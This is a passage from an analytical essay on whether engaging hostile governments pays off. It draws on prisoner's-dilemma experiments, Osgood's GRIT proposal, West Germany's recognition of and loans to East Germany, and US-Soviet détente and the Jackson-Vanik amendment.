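| Grim: stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 23.99 |
| Grim3: stop for good after three consecutive rounds with a defection | 1.79 | 9.02 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat: defect once after each defection | 2.40 | 8.71 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats: defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 29.67 |
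| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 28.13 |

When cooperation was worth most, tit-for-two-tats earned 24% more than Grim, which is neither lenient nor forgiving. But it earned only about 2% more than either tit-for-tat, which is forgiving but not lenient, or Grim3, which is lenient but not forgiving. Players did badly only if they neither waited before punishing nor stopped punishing afterwards. Grim3 probably benefits from the short games, though. Three consecutive rounds with an accident are rare in eight rounds, but they would almost certainly happen over decades, and Grim3 would then end cooperation for good.

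The ranking reverses when cooperation is worth little. With a benefit of 3 points, always defecting earned the most, tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much, and always cooperating lost money. People seem to have roughly understood this, since they cooperated in 32% of rounds in that version and in 49% to 61% of rounds in the three with larger benefits. Patience with a rival is therefore easier to defend when both sides would gain a lot from cooperating, such as in avoiding nuclear war, than when they would gain little.

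Leniency did not depend on kindness either, since players who gave more money to a stranger at the end of a session were no more likely to overlook a defection. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one repeat of the experiment, in 2016, and counts it as a success. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches a compatible result in a mathematical model where the players take turns, as governments often do. When moves sometimes go wrong, a strategy that punishes a defection and quickly returns to cooperation does well, while unconditional cooperation rarely appears.

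The success of leniency in the Harvard experiment depended on who was playing, because a lenient player can be exploited. When the benefit was 8 points, someone who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than any strategy people used. Nobody seems to have tried it, but players may not have noticed such a small advantage, or not have cared. With a benefit of 4 points, however, the best strategy of this kind would have earned about 5% more than the best strategy in use. A government with an intelligence service and years to study its opponent is more likely to find such a strategy than a volunteer who spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each decision.

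The experiment offers only modest evidence that contact makes a rival more cooperative. Players opened with cooperation 72% of the time if their previous partner had done so and 65% of the time otherwise. But even with a benefit of 8 points, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of their rounds, and meeting a cooperator did not make them more likely to cooperate next time. They could have earned far more by cooperating, but they had little chance of learning this because they almost never tried it.

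Reducing accidents helped more. When the error rate fell from 1/8 to 1/16, the share of rounds with cooperation rose from 59% to 82%, about the same as in games without errors (78%). Raising the benefit from 5 points to 8 made no significant difference. These results suggest that procedures for preventing accidental violations may do as much for cooperation as larger rewards.

Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt under uncertainty preserves good relationships through bad luck, but it can also protect a persistent offender. In *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022), players could cut their links to others in a network. In one condition, uncertainty about other players' records roughly halved the odds that someone would drop a neighbour who had cooperated at most twice in the last five rounds. In the other condition, the effect was smaller and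 not statistically significant.

These experiments do not test whether engagement entrenches a rival. In the Harvard game, the relationship had a 1/8 chance of ending after each round, whatever the players did. A defector who collected 8 points could not use them to survive longer or to do more damage in the next round. The experiment can therefore show which response to apparent cheating produces more cooperation within a relationship of a given length, which bears on the claim that engagement stabilises a rival's behaviour.

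### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The players in these games start on neutral terms, whereas rival governments may have been hostile for years. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of such hostility in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He had already described the idea to a Harvard audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He argued that the great powers were used to answering each other's moves, so the habit that drove the arms race could also reverse it. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

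Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, quotes six of Osgood's rules. Put in order, they amount to the following procedure:

1. The government chooses a conciliatory step that it sincerely means to take. The rival should not be able to predict its field, place or timing.
2. Before acting, the government announces the step in public, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to reciprocate in some form.
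3. It carries out the step whether or not the rival has agreed to anything.
4. It continues with further steps in different fields, such as science, trade, law and disarmament, for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
5. It takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

The early steps are unconditional, but the size of later steps becomes conditional. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

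Suppose the government gives up 1 unit in its first step and doubles the next step only if the rival has answered the last one. It would give up 5 units in total over five unanswered steps. If the rival answered each time, the government would give up 16 units in the fifth step alone. This approach limits the loss from a rival that never responds, but it offers less protection against an ambitious one that answers the first four steps and takes advantage of the fifth, although that rival would have made four concessions of its own by then. Small steps are also poor signals of sincerity because an insincere actor can easily imitate them.

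Psychologists tested parts of the scheme on people playing against a simulated opponent. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 people faced an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten trials. In the middle block, the opponent either continued to cooperate half the time or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the last block, it cooperated every time with everyone, so any difference between the groups there must come from the middle block. The design can therefore separate the effect of announced conciliation from the effect of facing a cooperative opponent.

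Another experiment tested whether an opponent should show firmness before it conciliates. The simulated opponent first responded to a penalty from the subject, then began making honest promises to cooperate. Subjects cooperated more at first if the opponent had retaliated with a penalty equal to their own than if it had retaliated with 5 or 20 points. The difference soon faded, presumably because the opponent never punished subjects who exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. Proportion seems to have mattered more than toughness, although firmness might have had a more lasting effect if it had continued.

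Santa Barbara (1972) addressed the same question in a doctoral thesis by examining how real pairs of players arrived at stable cooperation or conflict. The highly cooperative pairs combined signals of cooperation with firmness, a strategy Santa Barbara calls "cautious trust". This is consistent with Osgood's advice, but the pairs chose their own behaviour, so the selection effect can occur even in a laboratory. People who are good at combining cooperation with firmness may simply be better at the game.

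The best-known test of Osgood's idea outside the laboratory came in 1963, when President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Negotiators agreed on a hotline between the two capitals within ten days of the speech, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that year.

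The sequence fits Osgood's theory well, but both governments already had a reason to conciliate because they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous autumn. It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following a plan. The Belfer Center says he knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled not hearing of GRIT until much later and said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The gestures were also limited, since neither side gave up anything that would restrict its later options and the treaty still allowed underground testing.

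By autumn the exchange had stalled, although the Soviet Union was still responding. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni attributed this to American worries that public hopes were running too high, objections from allies, especially West Germany, and an approaching election year. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so Washington had to keep responding or risk souring relations. Laboratory players have no allies or voters to answer to, so these experiments miss the pressures that seem to have ended the most promising case.

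### Gestures that observers discount

In survey experiments, researchers describe an imaginary rival to a sample of the public, vary one detail at random, and ask what people think the rival intends. In *Quick on the Draw*, that detail was a movement of troops. American respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see even the removal of a large part as conciliatory.

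This is a problem for the theory of costly signals, which assumes that observers will recognise a costly withdrawal as costly. Some of the scepticism is reasonable, since a rival can send withdrawn troops back. But people who treat a small mobilisation as proof of hostility are likely to make the mistake that drives Jervis's spiral.

The effect could accumulate. An observer might put the chance that a rival is fearful rather than ambitious at 40%. If a fearful rival is three times as likely as an ambitious one to withdraw troops, and an ambitious rival is three times as likely as a fearful one to mobilise them, the observer should raise the estimate to 67% after a withdrawal and return it to 40% after a later mobilisation. But if the observer discounts the withdrawal, and treats a fearful rival as only 1.2 times as likely to withdraw, the estimate rises to 44% and then falls to 21% after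 the mobilisation. That is about half the original estimate, although the two moves should have cancelled out.

If publics do read gestures in this way, Osgood's advice to persist through silence and setbacks becomes more important, but also harder for an elected government to follow. Its voters would see little reason to answer a rival's concessions, and if the rival's public shares the bias, the government's own concessions would get little credit abroad. The American sample doesn't show whether the rival's public does share it. Officials may also read troop movements differently from the public, since they have intelligence reports and often years of experience with the rival. But that experience may also have given them firmer views about the rival, and more reason to explain away a gesture that doesn't fit.

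## Archival history: West Germany's recognition of East Germany and its loans

In 1969 West Germany still refused to recognise East Germany as a state, but by 1984 it was guaranteeing East Germany's bank loans. The case is well documented because historians could read East Germany's secret papers soon after the state collapsed, including its negotiators' notes and its planners' figures. They can compare what officials said in public with what they wrote for each other, which is impossible with most rivals.

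### Bahr's paradox

In August 1961 East Germany built a wall through Berlin to stop its citizens from leaving. Two years later Egon Bahr, an adviser to West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, proposed a new policy in *Change through Rapprochement* (Bahr, 1963), a speech at a Protestant academy in Tutzing. Bahr assumed that the Soviet Union would never let the West take East Germany away from it. He concluded that trying to topple the regime was futile and that only the regime itself could make changes. He thought it had built the Wall because it feared for its survival, and that it might accept the risk of loosening the border if the West reduced that fear enough. Trade would help by improving living conditions, which would ease tension inside the country.

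Bahr admitted that it sounded paradoxical to overcome the status quo by "not changing the status quo for the time being". He wanted to make the East German dictatorship feel safer so that it would become less harsh. He therefore intended the stabilisation that later critics complained about, and the dispute is over whether the regime then became less harsh.

His argument resembles Jervis's spiral model, in which concessions calm a frightened rival. It differs in that the East German leaders feared not only the West but also their own citizens, and West Germany could not remove that second fear by promising to leave the border alone.

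Brandt became chancellor in 1969 and carried out the policy, known as Ostpolitik. He never used Bahr's slogan because he thought people would misread it. In 1977 he wrote that détente had not been developed as a strategy for abolishing communist regimes. In *Willy Brandts Ostpolitik*, a lecture to the foundation named after Brandt, Rother (2025) defends this as realism, since Soviet troops had crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and in Hungary in 1956. Bahr had said much the same 14 years before Brandt's statement, so Brandt did not invent it as an excuse after the policy had disappointed people. But his position had changed since 1960. In a speech that November, quoted in *Reassessing Germany's Ostpolitik. Part 1* (Cary, 2000), he called the battle against communist inhumanity "a patriotic duty" and praised East Germans who went to prison for resisting.

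### Recognition, step by step

Before 1969 West Germany claimed to speak for all Germans and threatened to break off relations with countries that recognised East Germany. It also refused to accept Poland's western border. As Rother points out, this made it the only state in Europe that wanted to revise the post-war borders, and few people in Eastern Europe trusted its assurance that it would do so peacefully. The Soviet Union offered coexistence on condition that West Germany accept the existing borders.

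Brandt's government negotiated with Moscow first. In treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970, it accepted the existing borders. Soviet negotiators wanted the text to call the borders "unalterable", but the West Germans insisted on "inviolable", which still allowed states to change them by agreement, as they did when Germany was reunified in 1990.

The Basic Treaty with East Germany followed in December 1972. Each government now treated the other as a state, but West Germany still did not regard East Germany as a foreign country, so the two exchanged "permanent missions" instead of embassies. Travel became easier, but only for West Germans going east. Bavaria, where the conservative Franz Josef Strauss led the ruling party, challenged the treaty in the constitutional court but failed to overturn it. Both German states joined the United Nations in September 1973.

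According to Rother, East Germany then lost interest in making further concessions. Bonn could not realistically withdraw recognition once it had granted it, which is the problem Haass and O'Sullivan saw with single large rewards. The timing also counts against Bahr's theory, because the regime gave less just after it had become more secure than ever. The Soviet Union fits the theory better, since Rother argues that Moscow was readier to negotiate after its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia had restored its control over its allies.

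Brandt's government pursued Ostpolitik alongside defence rather than in place of it. While the talks went on, it modernised the army and spent more than 3% of national income on defence.

### Payments for roads, trade and prisoners

West Germany also made regular payments, which gave it more continuing leverage than recognition did. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, so traffic to and from the city had to cross East German territory. From the early 1970s Bonn paid a yearly lump sum for this in place of charges on individual travellers. The sums became large enough that in October 1989 East German officials suggested using the payments for 1996 to 1999 as security for loans of 2 to 3 billion marks. If the payments were meant to cover the loans in full, they would have had to average 500 to 750 million marks a year.

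The interest-free trade credit, known as the "swing", worked like an overdraft. The two states settled their trade through special accounts, and when East Germany bought more than it sold, West Germany let it run a deficit up to an agreed ceiling. At a market rate of 8%, for example, an overdraft of 100 million marks would have saved East Germany 8 million marks a year in interest. East Germany could spend the credit only on West German goods, so it was less useful to the regime than cash and more popular with West German exporters.

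Payments for the release of political prisoners began in the early 1960s, before Bonn recognised East Germany. The deals ran through church channels, and *KoKo Mythos und Realität*, a history of the organisation that raised East Germany's foreign currency, lists them under "church business". They freed people who would otherwise have spent years in jail, but they also created a moral hazard. In Bapat's model of military aid, a government loses its payments when it ends the problem the aid is meant to address. East Germany, by contrast, was paid for each prisoner it released, so it could profit from releases while continuing to jail other people. The payments made repression less expensive for the regime, though they do not prove that its courts convicted people in order to sell them, since a dictatorship has other reasons to jail its opponents.

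### The loans of 1983 and 1984

By the early 1980s East Germany was struggling to pay its Western creditors. Poland had declared itself unable to pay in 1981, and East Germany was about to do the same, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of secret police files. One plan was to raise money through a joint German finance company in Switzerland. In the end the rescue came through Strauss, who had spent the previous decade attacking Ostpolitik. Cary recounts that Strauss had feared that playing down the goal of unity would allow East Germany to consolidate itself.

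His partner was Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, a trade official and secret police officer who ran the foreign-currency organisation. Kieninger counts 13 personal meetings and hundreds of messages between the two men in 1983 and 1984 in *Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski*. Schalck reported directly to Erich Honecker, the East German leader, and to Günter Mittag, who ran the economy. The rest of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was not involved.

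On 29 June 1983 the West German government approved a guarantee for a bank loan of DM 1 billion to East Germany. East Germany made no visible concession until September, when it stopped requiring children visiting from the West to exchange a minimum sum. Soon afterwards it began to dismantle the automatic shooting devices along the border. In November the two governments reached a postal agreement that improved communication between their countries.

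The same month, the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to go ahead with deploying new American nuclear missiles (Meiers 2019, *Between the Blocs*). The Soviet Union broke off its missile talks with the United States the next day. Bonn was therefore strengthening its military position against the Soviet bloc while helping East Germany avoid default, and the two German states stayed in contact even though the superpowers had stopped negotiating.

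The second loan, in July 1984, was for DM 950 million over five years. Philipp Jenninger, the minister who announced it, set out the terms in a statement published as *Billion Mark Loans and Humanitarian Concessions* (Jenninger, 1984). A Luxembourg subsidiary of Deutsche Bank lent the money at the usual market rate, and the federal government guaranteed it, so taxpayers would lose money only if East Germany defaulted. In return, or at least at the same time, East Germany cut the minimum sum that visiting pensioners had to exchange to DM 15 and allowed people on short trips across the border to stay until midnight on the following day. Jenninger acknowledged that Bonn had not obtained a lower minimum exchange for all travellers, and that East Germans of working age still had little freedom to travel.

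The largest change was in emigration. The number of people who left East Germany legally rose from 7,729 in 1983 to 34,982 in 1984, according to Chronik der Mauer, a website on the history of the Wall. Jenninger had told the public to expect several thousand that year. For those who left, this was probably the most valuable thing Bonn obtained. It may also have suited the regime, which could get rid of discontented citizens without changing anything for the rest.

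### What East Germany promised

No contract linked the loans to these measures. Kieninger found assurances and "non-papers" (unsigned notes without official standing), and he reports that East Germany refused to accept a binding commitment or deadline. Honecker needed the money, but he also had to be able to tell Moscow that he had not sold any of his country's sovereignty. Jenninger helped him make that claim by saying that East Germany had decided on the measures "as a sovereign authority".

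Strauss later claimed that he had obtained specific concessions in return for the money. According to Cary, the British historian Timothy Garton Ash, a critic of much of Ostpolitik, concluded in *In Europe's Name* (1993) that East German documents support Strauss. This is compatible with Kieninger's account, because the promises, though apparently specific, could not have been enforced.

The loans therefore came with conditions in practice, though the written terms included none. Bonn paid first and had to trust East Germany to meet them. Bonn's main protection was that East Germany would want another loan, which it did within about a year. After the Basic Treaty, by contrast, East Germany had little left to gain from good behaviour and stopped making concessions.

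Much of the evidence for what Strauss and Schalck said to each other comes from Schalck's own transcripts. He recorded Strauss complaining that trying to pin Chancellor Helmut Kohl to a decision was like nailing down a pudding. Schalck was writing for the men who controlled his career, so he had good reason to show how freely Strauss confided in him. The dates of the concessions are more reliable, because people on both sides of the border could see whether the devices were still there.

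The Soviet leadership also saw that East Germany was making political concessions for money. In 1984 it accused Honecker of selling out socialism for economic help and made clear that it would not tolerate more such concessions. Bonn could use East Germany's need for cash to press it, but a frightened government in Moscow could still limit what East Germany conceded.

### The debt in October 1989

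Honecker fell from power on 18 October 1989, after weeks of mass flight and demonstrations. His successor, Egon Krenz, asked for an honest account of the economy. The planning chief Gerhard Schürer and four other officials, including Schalck, delivered it on 30 October. Their report, *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989), gave the following figures for the country's debt to the West in valuta marks, an accounting unit roughly equal to the West German mark.

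| Date | Debt in billions of valuta marks |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2 |
| 1980–86 | About 28 |
| End of 1989 | 49 |
| End of 1990, forecast | About 57 |

In the 1970s East Germany imported 21 billion more than it exported and borrowed to cover the difference. In the early 1980s it held the debt steady by burning brown coal at home and selling oil products abroad while prices were high. When those prices fell, its export surplus shrank to about 1 billion in total from 1986 to 1988, while interest and other borrowing costs came to about 13 billion. By 1989 the repayments and interest due in a single year equalled 150% of its exports to the West. Schürer and colleagues gave 25% as the level international lenders considered safe.

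Stopping the debt from growing in 1990 would have required cutting living standards by 25% to 30%, which East German officials warned would make the country ungovernable. Default would have brought in the International Monetary Fund, which they expected to demand privatisation and an end to subsidies. They instead proposed economic reform and new loans from Bonn.

They also proposed telling Bonn that closer cooperation could make the existing form of the border unnecessary before the end of the century. Someone crossed this passage out by hand in the working copy for the Politburo meeting of 31 October. Either the leaders were unwilling to trade away the Wall even then, or they did not want the offer in writing. The Wall opened nine days later without a bargain.

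The figures should be read with some caution. According to histat, a database of historical statistics, East Germany never defined the valuta mark properly, which makes its accounts hard to interpret. Later researchers put the net debt well below 49 billion, partly because Schalck's organisation held foreign-currency reserves that the planners had not counted. The officials who compiled the figures also had an interest in blaming the leaders who had just fallen, and Schalck wanted more deals with Bonn. But the Politburo based its decisions on these figures, and Krenz repeated them to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on 1 November. According to the East German record, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Egon Krenz* (1989), Gorbachev was astonished and asked whether they were exact.

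### Did the money prolong the dictatorship?

Garton Ash and other critics of Ostpolitik argue that recognition and money helped keep the dictatorship going. Few dispute that they did so in the short term. Kieninger, who is sympathetic to the loans, writes that they stabilised the regime and saved it from insolvency. According to GHDI's *Günter Mittag und Franz Josef Strauß in Bonn*, an entry in an online collection of historical documents, the loans delayed bankruptcy for half a decade.

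However, the loans totalled only DM 1.95 billion, about 7% of East Germany's debt at the time. Their value probably lay mostly in the federal guarantee, which suggested to other banks that Bonn would not let East Germany default.

The loans also gave the regime time to reform, which it did not use. Schürer and colleagues believed that in 1985 the country could still, with great effort, have earned the export surplus it needed, but that by 1989 it was too late. The leadership had plenty of warning. *Estranged yet Entangled* (Hoffmann, Wentker and Zatlin, 2025) describes how planners knew by the mid-1970s that the country could not afford its level of consumption, and how Honecker feared that austerity would cause unrest. In April 1988 Schürer asked Honecker for a fundamental change of course. Mittag rejected the proposals in May, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Zur Prüfung des Materials des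 SPK-Vorsitzenden Gerhard Schürer zum Volkswirtschaftsplan 1989* (1988).

Some defenders of engagement see Western lending as a trap. Rother argues that the loans helped communist governments through emergencies but drew most of them into debts they could not escape. The Schürer report supports him on the outcome, since by October 1989 East Germany's planners saw no way forward without West German help.

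The evidence gives less support to the idea that West German policy created East Germany's debt trap. Most of the debt had other sources, and more than 20 billion of it appeared after 1985. Krenz told Gorbachev that the debt was so high because a Western lending boycott of the socialist countries had forced East Germany to borrow at very high rates. By that account, pressure rather than engagement caused the trap. But Krenz had spent years in the leadership that ran up the debt, and his planners blamed consumption and imports.

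The documents also do not show that Bonn intended to bankrupt East Germany. In 1963 Bahr called it an illusion to think that economic trouble might bring the regime down. In 1984 Jenninger said that the loan would help stabilise dialogue and cooperation. If dependence on Western money helped end the regime, it did so in a way that the policy's designers had neither planned nor thought possible.

### Dissidents, contacts and peace

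The charge that Bonn neglected dissidents is easier to test, and the evidence supports it fairly well. When the independent trade union Solidarity challenged communist rule in Poland in 1980 and 1981, Brandt, Bahr and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt all urged caution, fearing that the union was endangering détente and perhaps peace. Rother concedes that the creators of Ostpolitik paid too much attention to governments and failed to grasp how society was changing. In 1984 the imprisoned Polish dissident Adam Michnik complained that Brandt, who had fled the Nazis as a young man, had forgotten "how bitter is the taste of that prison food".

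Garton Ash offers a psychological explanation. He compares the years from 1961 to 1989 to a hostage crisis, in which West German officials were negotiating for the people of East Germany and West Berlin. He argues that it is hard to compliment people and pay them hard currency for years and still regard them as criminals.

More damaging evidence appears in the record of Krenz's visit to Moscow, where Gorbachev told him that Brandt would regard East Germany's disappearance as a spectacular defeat for Social Democracy. If Brandt said this, he had come to value the regime's survival for its own sake. But the record is an East German note of Gorbachev's account of what Brandt had said, and Gorbachev was trying to reassure a nervous ally. By December 1989 Brandt was saying publicly that a new phase had begun and that more far-reaching things were now at stake.

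The claim that engagement multiplied contacts is also well supported. Berliners could cross the Wall on passes from 1963, West Germans could visit more easily from 1973, and growing numbers of East Germans travelled west from the mid-1980s. Rother argues that these contacts showed East Germans how much freer and richer the West was, though many could already see some of this on West German television. Krenz complained to Gorbachev that when prominent East Germans travelled to West Germany, ordinary citizens demanded the same right. Gorbachev replied that the matter had to be reconsidered, because East Germans would remain dissatisfied unless they could visit their relatives. He had said earlier in the conversation that contacts between the two states could not be prevented, only controlled and steered. Neither man had any reason to exaggerate the success of West German policy, so their worry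 is good evidence that contact was weakening the regime's control.

But contact did not make the East German leaders themselves more liberal, as Bahr had hoped it would. They dismantled the shooting devices when they were short of money and kept the Wall throughout. In February 1989 border guards shot dead Chris Gueffroy, a 20-year-old who was trying to cross it. Rother admits that an observer in the mid-1980s would have had to conclude that Ostpolitik made peace more secure but failed to change the East. Gorbachev, whose reforms made the later changes possible, came to power in 1985 after several years of renewed confrontation, so Rother does not claim that rapprochement directly produced him.

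The defenders' claim about peace needs narrowing. Rother himself doubts that Ostpolitik was necessary to prevent a third world war, because leaders on both sides already feared nuclear weapons. His argument that Ostpolitik changed how Moscow saw West Germany is stronger. The Soviet Union agreed to reunification in 1990 largely because it no longer regarded West Germany as a threat, which he notes Garton Ash also accepts. Reunification was hardly what Moscow had wanted from the treaties, and on 1 November 1989 Gorbachev was still praising them for having secured recognition of two German states.

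Rother also credits the contacts and the trust they built with helping keep the revolution of 1989 peaceful. Krenz told Gorbachev that the police would not act against demonstrators and that border guards would fire only if their lives or health were in danger. He described this as a decision to solve political problems by political means. Fear of losing Western credit may have played a part, but Krenz did not say so, and the inference rests on East Germany's finances.

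### If Bonn had refused the loans

The files record what the leaders wanted, agreed to and feared, but historians can't tell from them how long East Germany would have lasted if Bonn had refused to guarantee the loans in 1983. The loans can have prolonged the regime by at most about six years and four months, the time between the first guarantee and the opening of the Wall. That maximum assumes the regime would have fallen immediately without them.

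East Germany probably would not have collapsed without the loans. *KoKo Mythos und Realität* treats them as one of several ways East Germany got through the crisis, along with more foreign trade, Soviet help, expensive oil deals with Austria and Sweden, and shortages imposed on its own population. A state can also go bankrupt without collapsing. Poland stopped paying its creditors in 1981, but its communist rulers held on until 1989, the same year East Germany's fell.

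A collapse in 1983 might also have been much more dangerous than the one in 1989. The Soviet Union had used troops to save the East German regime in 1953, and nothing suggested in 1983 that it would refuse to do so again. If the regime posed a 1% risk of disaster each year, six more years of it would add a risk of about 6%. On safety grounds alone, the loans would then be justified if a collapse in 1983 would have been at least six percentage points more likely to end in disaster than the collapse of 1989. That is quite plausible, because Moscow and Washington were in the middle of a missile crisis, but nobody can estimate the difference reliably.

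This calculation includes only the risk of a disaster. It leaves out the roughly 16 million people who had to live under the dictatorship for however many extra years the loans kept it in power, and the thousands who were able to leave in 1984, perhaps because of the loans.

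## Archival history: Western trade, credit and the Helsinki accords with the Soviet bloc

While West Germany was negotiating with East Germany, the United States tried a larger bargain with the Soviet Union. It had less leverage than West Germany, because the Soviet Union wanted Western grain and machinery but could survive without them. The evidence is also thinner, because historians have read far more East German files than Soviet ones. Some of the best evidence comes from a few Politburo papers and from documents that a KGB officer passed to France.

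### The bargain of 1972

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms agreements in Moscow, one restricting missile defences and the other freezing the number of missile launchers for five years. They also signed a statement of Basic Principles in which, according to ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, each government accepted the other's legitimacy and promised not to interfere in its internal affairs. That summer the United States offered the Soviet Union credit to buy grain. In October Nixon promised to ask Congress for normal tariffs on Soviet goods, meaning the rates charged on imports from most other countries.

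Under Kissinger's policy of linkage, Moscow would have to show restraint to keep Western trade and credit. He also expected trade to draw the Soviet economy gradually into the world economy and make US-Soviet relations more stable.

According to Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, Soviet buyers secretly bought a quarter of the 1972 American grain harvest after tapping grain dealers' telephones to hear both sides of the market. American taxpayers had subsidised the exports, and consumers then paid higher prices for grain. The episode led some officials to begin doubting Soviet intentions, including Weiss, who later worked on economic policy for the National Security Council.

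Brezhnev's aims in the bargain are still unclear. Weiss quotes him telling the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed capitalist credits for a while, and that its arms programmes would allow a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. In 1974 he told President Ford that the billions going into nuclear weapons would be better spent on the people. He may have been selling détente, first to hardliners and then to Americans. A 1971 report to the Politburo, quoted in the Hoover Institution essay on Kissinger, called for the United States to avoid direct confrontation and accept Soviet interests. That position is consistent with either a fear of war or a desire for cover for expansion.

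### Arms limits, Angola and Afghanistan

The arms agreements outlasted détente. The treaty on missile defences stayed in force until 2002, and both governments broadly respected the launcher limits into the mid-1980s, though these still allowed them to put more warheads on each missile. In 1975 the Pentagon's intelligence agency accused Moscow of cheating, and the following year Reagan claimed that America had fallen to second place. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the Soviet Union had a large lead in total explosive power by 1970, but in 1977 the United States still had 11 times as many nuclear weapons on bombers.

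The Soviet Union showed much less restraint in the developing world. In 1975 Soviet arms and Cuban troops helped a Marxist movement take power in Angola, and in December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Critics concluded that Moscow had taken the benefits of détente and given nothing in return. Kissinger replied that Congress had never let him deliver the benefits. In December 1975 he complained that disputes at home had deprived him of both the trade he had meant to offer in exchange for Soviet moderation and the means to resist Soviet intervention in Angola.

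The dates give Kissinger some support. Moscow renounced the 1972 trade agreement in January 1975, after Congress had attached conditions to it, and Cuban troops arrived in Angola in large numbers that autumn. But Moscow had armed Egypt and Syria, and it threatened to send its own troops during their war with Israel in October 1973, when normal tariffs were still on offer. The prospect of trade evidently didn't restrain it much then.

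The two governments also disagreed about what Moscow had to do in return for the benefits, and a conditional policy is difficult to enforce if the rival never accepted the condition. In 1975 Moscow said publicly that détente did not rule out support for "national liberation" movements, so by its own account it had not broken the bargain in Angola.

By the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States had little left to withdraw. President Carter stopped most grain sales, several computer sales and equipment for a Soviet truck plant. Other countries replaced much of the grain, and the Soviet army stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

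Nurullayev and Ray (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Diplomatic Strategies*, offer statistical support for firmness. They scored 93 crises from the end of the Second World War to the late 1970s for the military containment steps, diplomatic steps and direct uses of force that the United States chose. The predicted chance of an outcome that advanced American interests rose from about 24% at the lowest level of containment to 75% at the highest, while diplomacy had no significant effect.

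This is weak evidence against détente. The diplomatic score combines protests, mediation and decisions to take no military action, and it leaves out trade and credit. Governments may also commit forces mainly where they expect to succeed, which would produce the same pattern even if the forces made no difference. A crisis that advanced American interests was also not necessarily safe, since nuclear threats count most toward the containment score.

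### Jackson-Vanik and Jewish emigration

Congress made normal trade conditional on emigration. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a "diploma tax" on emigrants with higher education, which The Forward reports could exceed ten years' salary. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment denying normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president obtained a yearly waiver. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment.

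Kissinger wanted to rely on private assurances, but Jackson wanted a public commitment. The amendment became law in January 1975, and Moscow renounced the trade agreement the same month. Congress had also capped new American export credits at $300 million over four years, so the Soviet Union would have received little credit even if it had complied.

Jackson-Vanik is a useful test of public linkage because the demand was clear and the results can be counted. The figures below, in thousands, are totals across the destinations listed in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts 2021). They include relatives who left with Jewish emigrants.

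| Year | Total | To Israel | Year | Total | To Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1980 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| 1971 | 13.1 | 13.0 | 1981 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 1982 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 1983 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 16.7 | 1984 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 1985 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 1986 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1987 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
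| 1978 | 28.9 | 12.0 | 1988 | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 17.3 | 1989 | 69.5 | 12.9 |

The Hoover Institution essay and other defences of quiet diplomacy attribute the fall in emigration after 1973 to public pressure. But emigration fell by 41% in 1974, before the amendment became law. Moscow may have been reacting to the debate in Congress, or fewer people may have wanted to leave. The October 1973 war had probably made Israel less attractive. Between 1973 and 1975 the number going to Israel fell by 25,000, while the number going elsewhere rose by 3,400. Since everyone left on an Israeli visa, the change in destinations probably reflects the emigrants' choices more than Soviet policy.

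Supporters of the amendment point instead to the years after 1975. *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, a 1987 report by the news agency JTA, records their claim that it was instrumental in the release of many tens of thousands of Jews. Emigration almost quadrupled between 1975 and 1979, then fell by 98% by 1984. The same law was in force throughout, so it cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall, though it might in combination with changes in how much Moscow wanted American trade.

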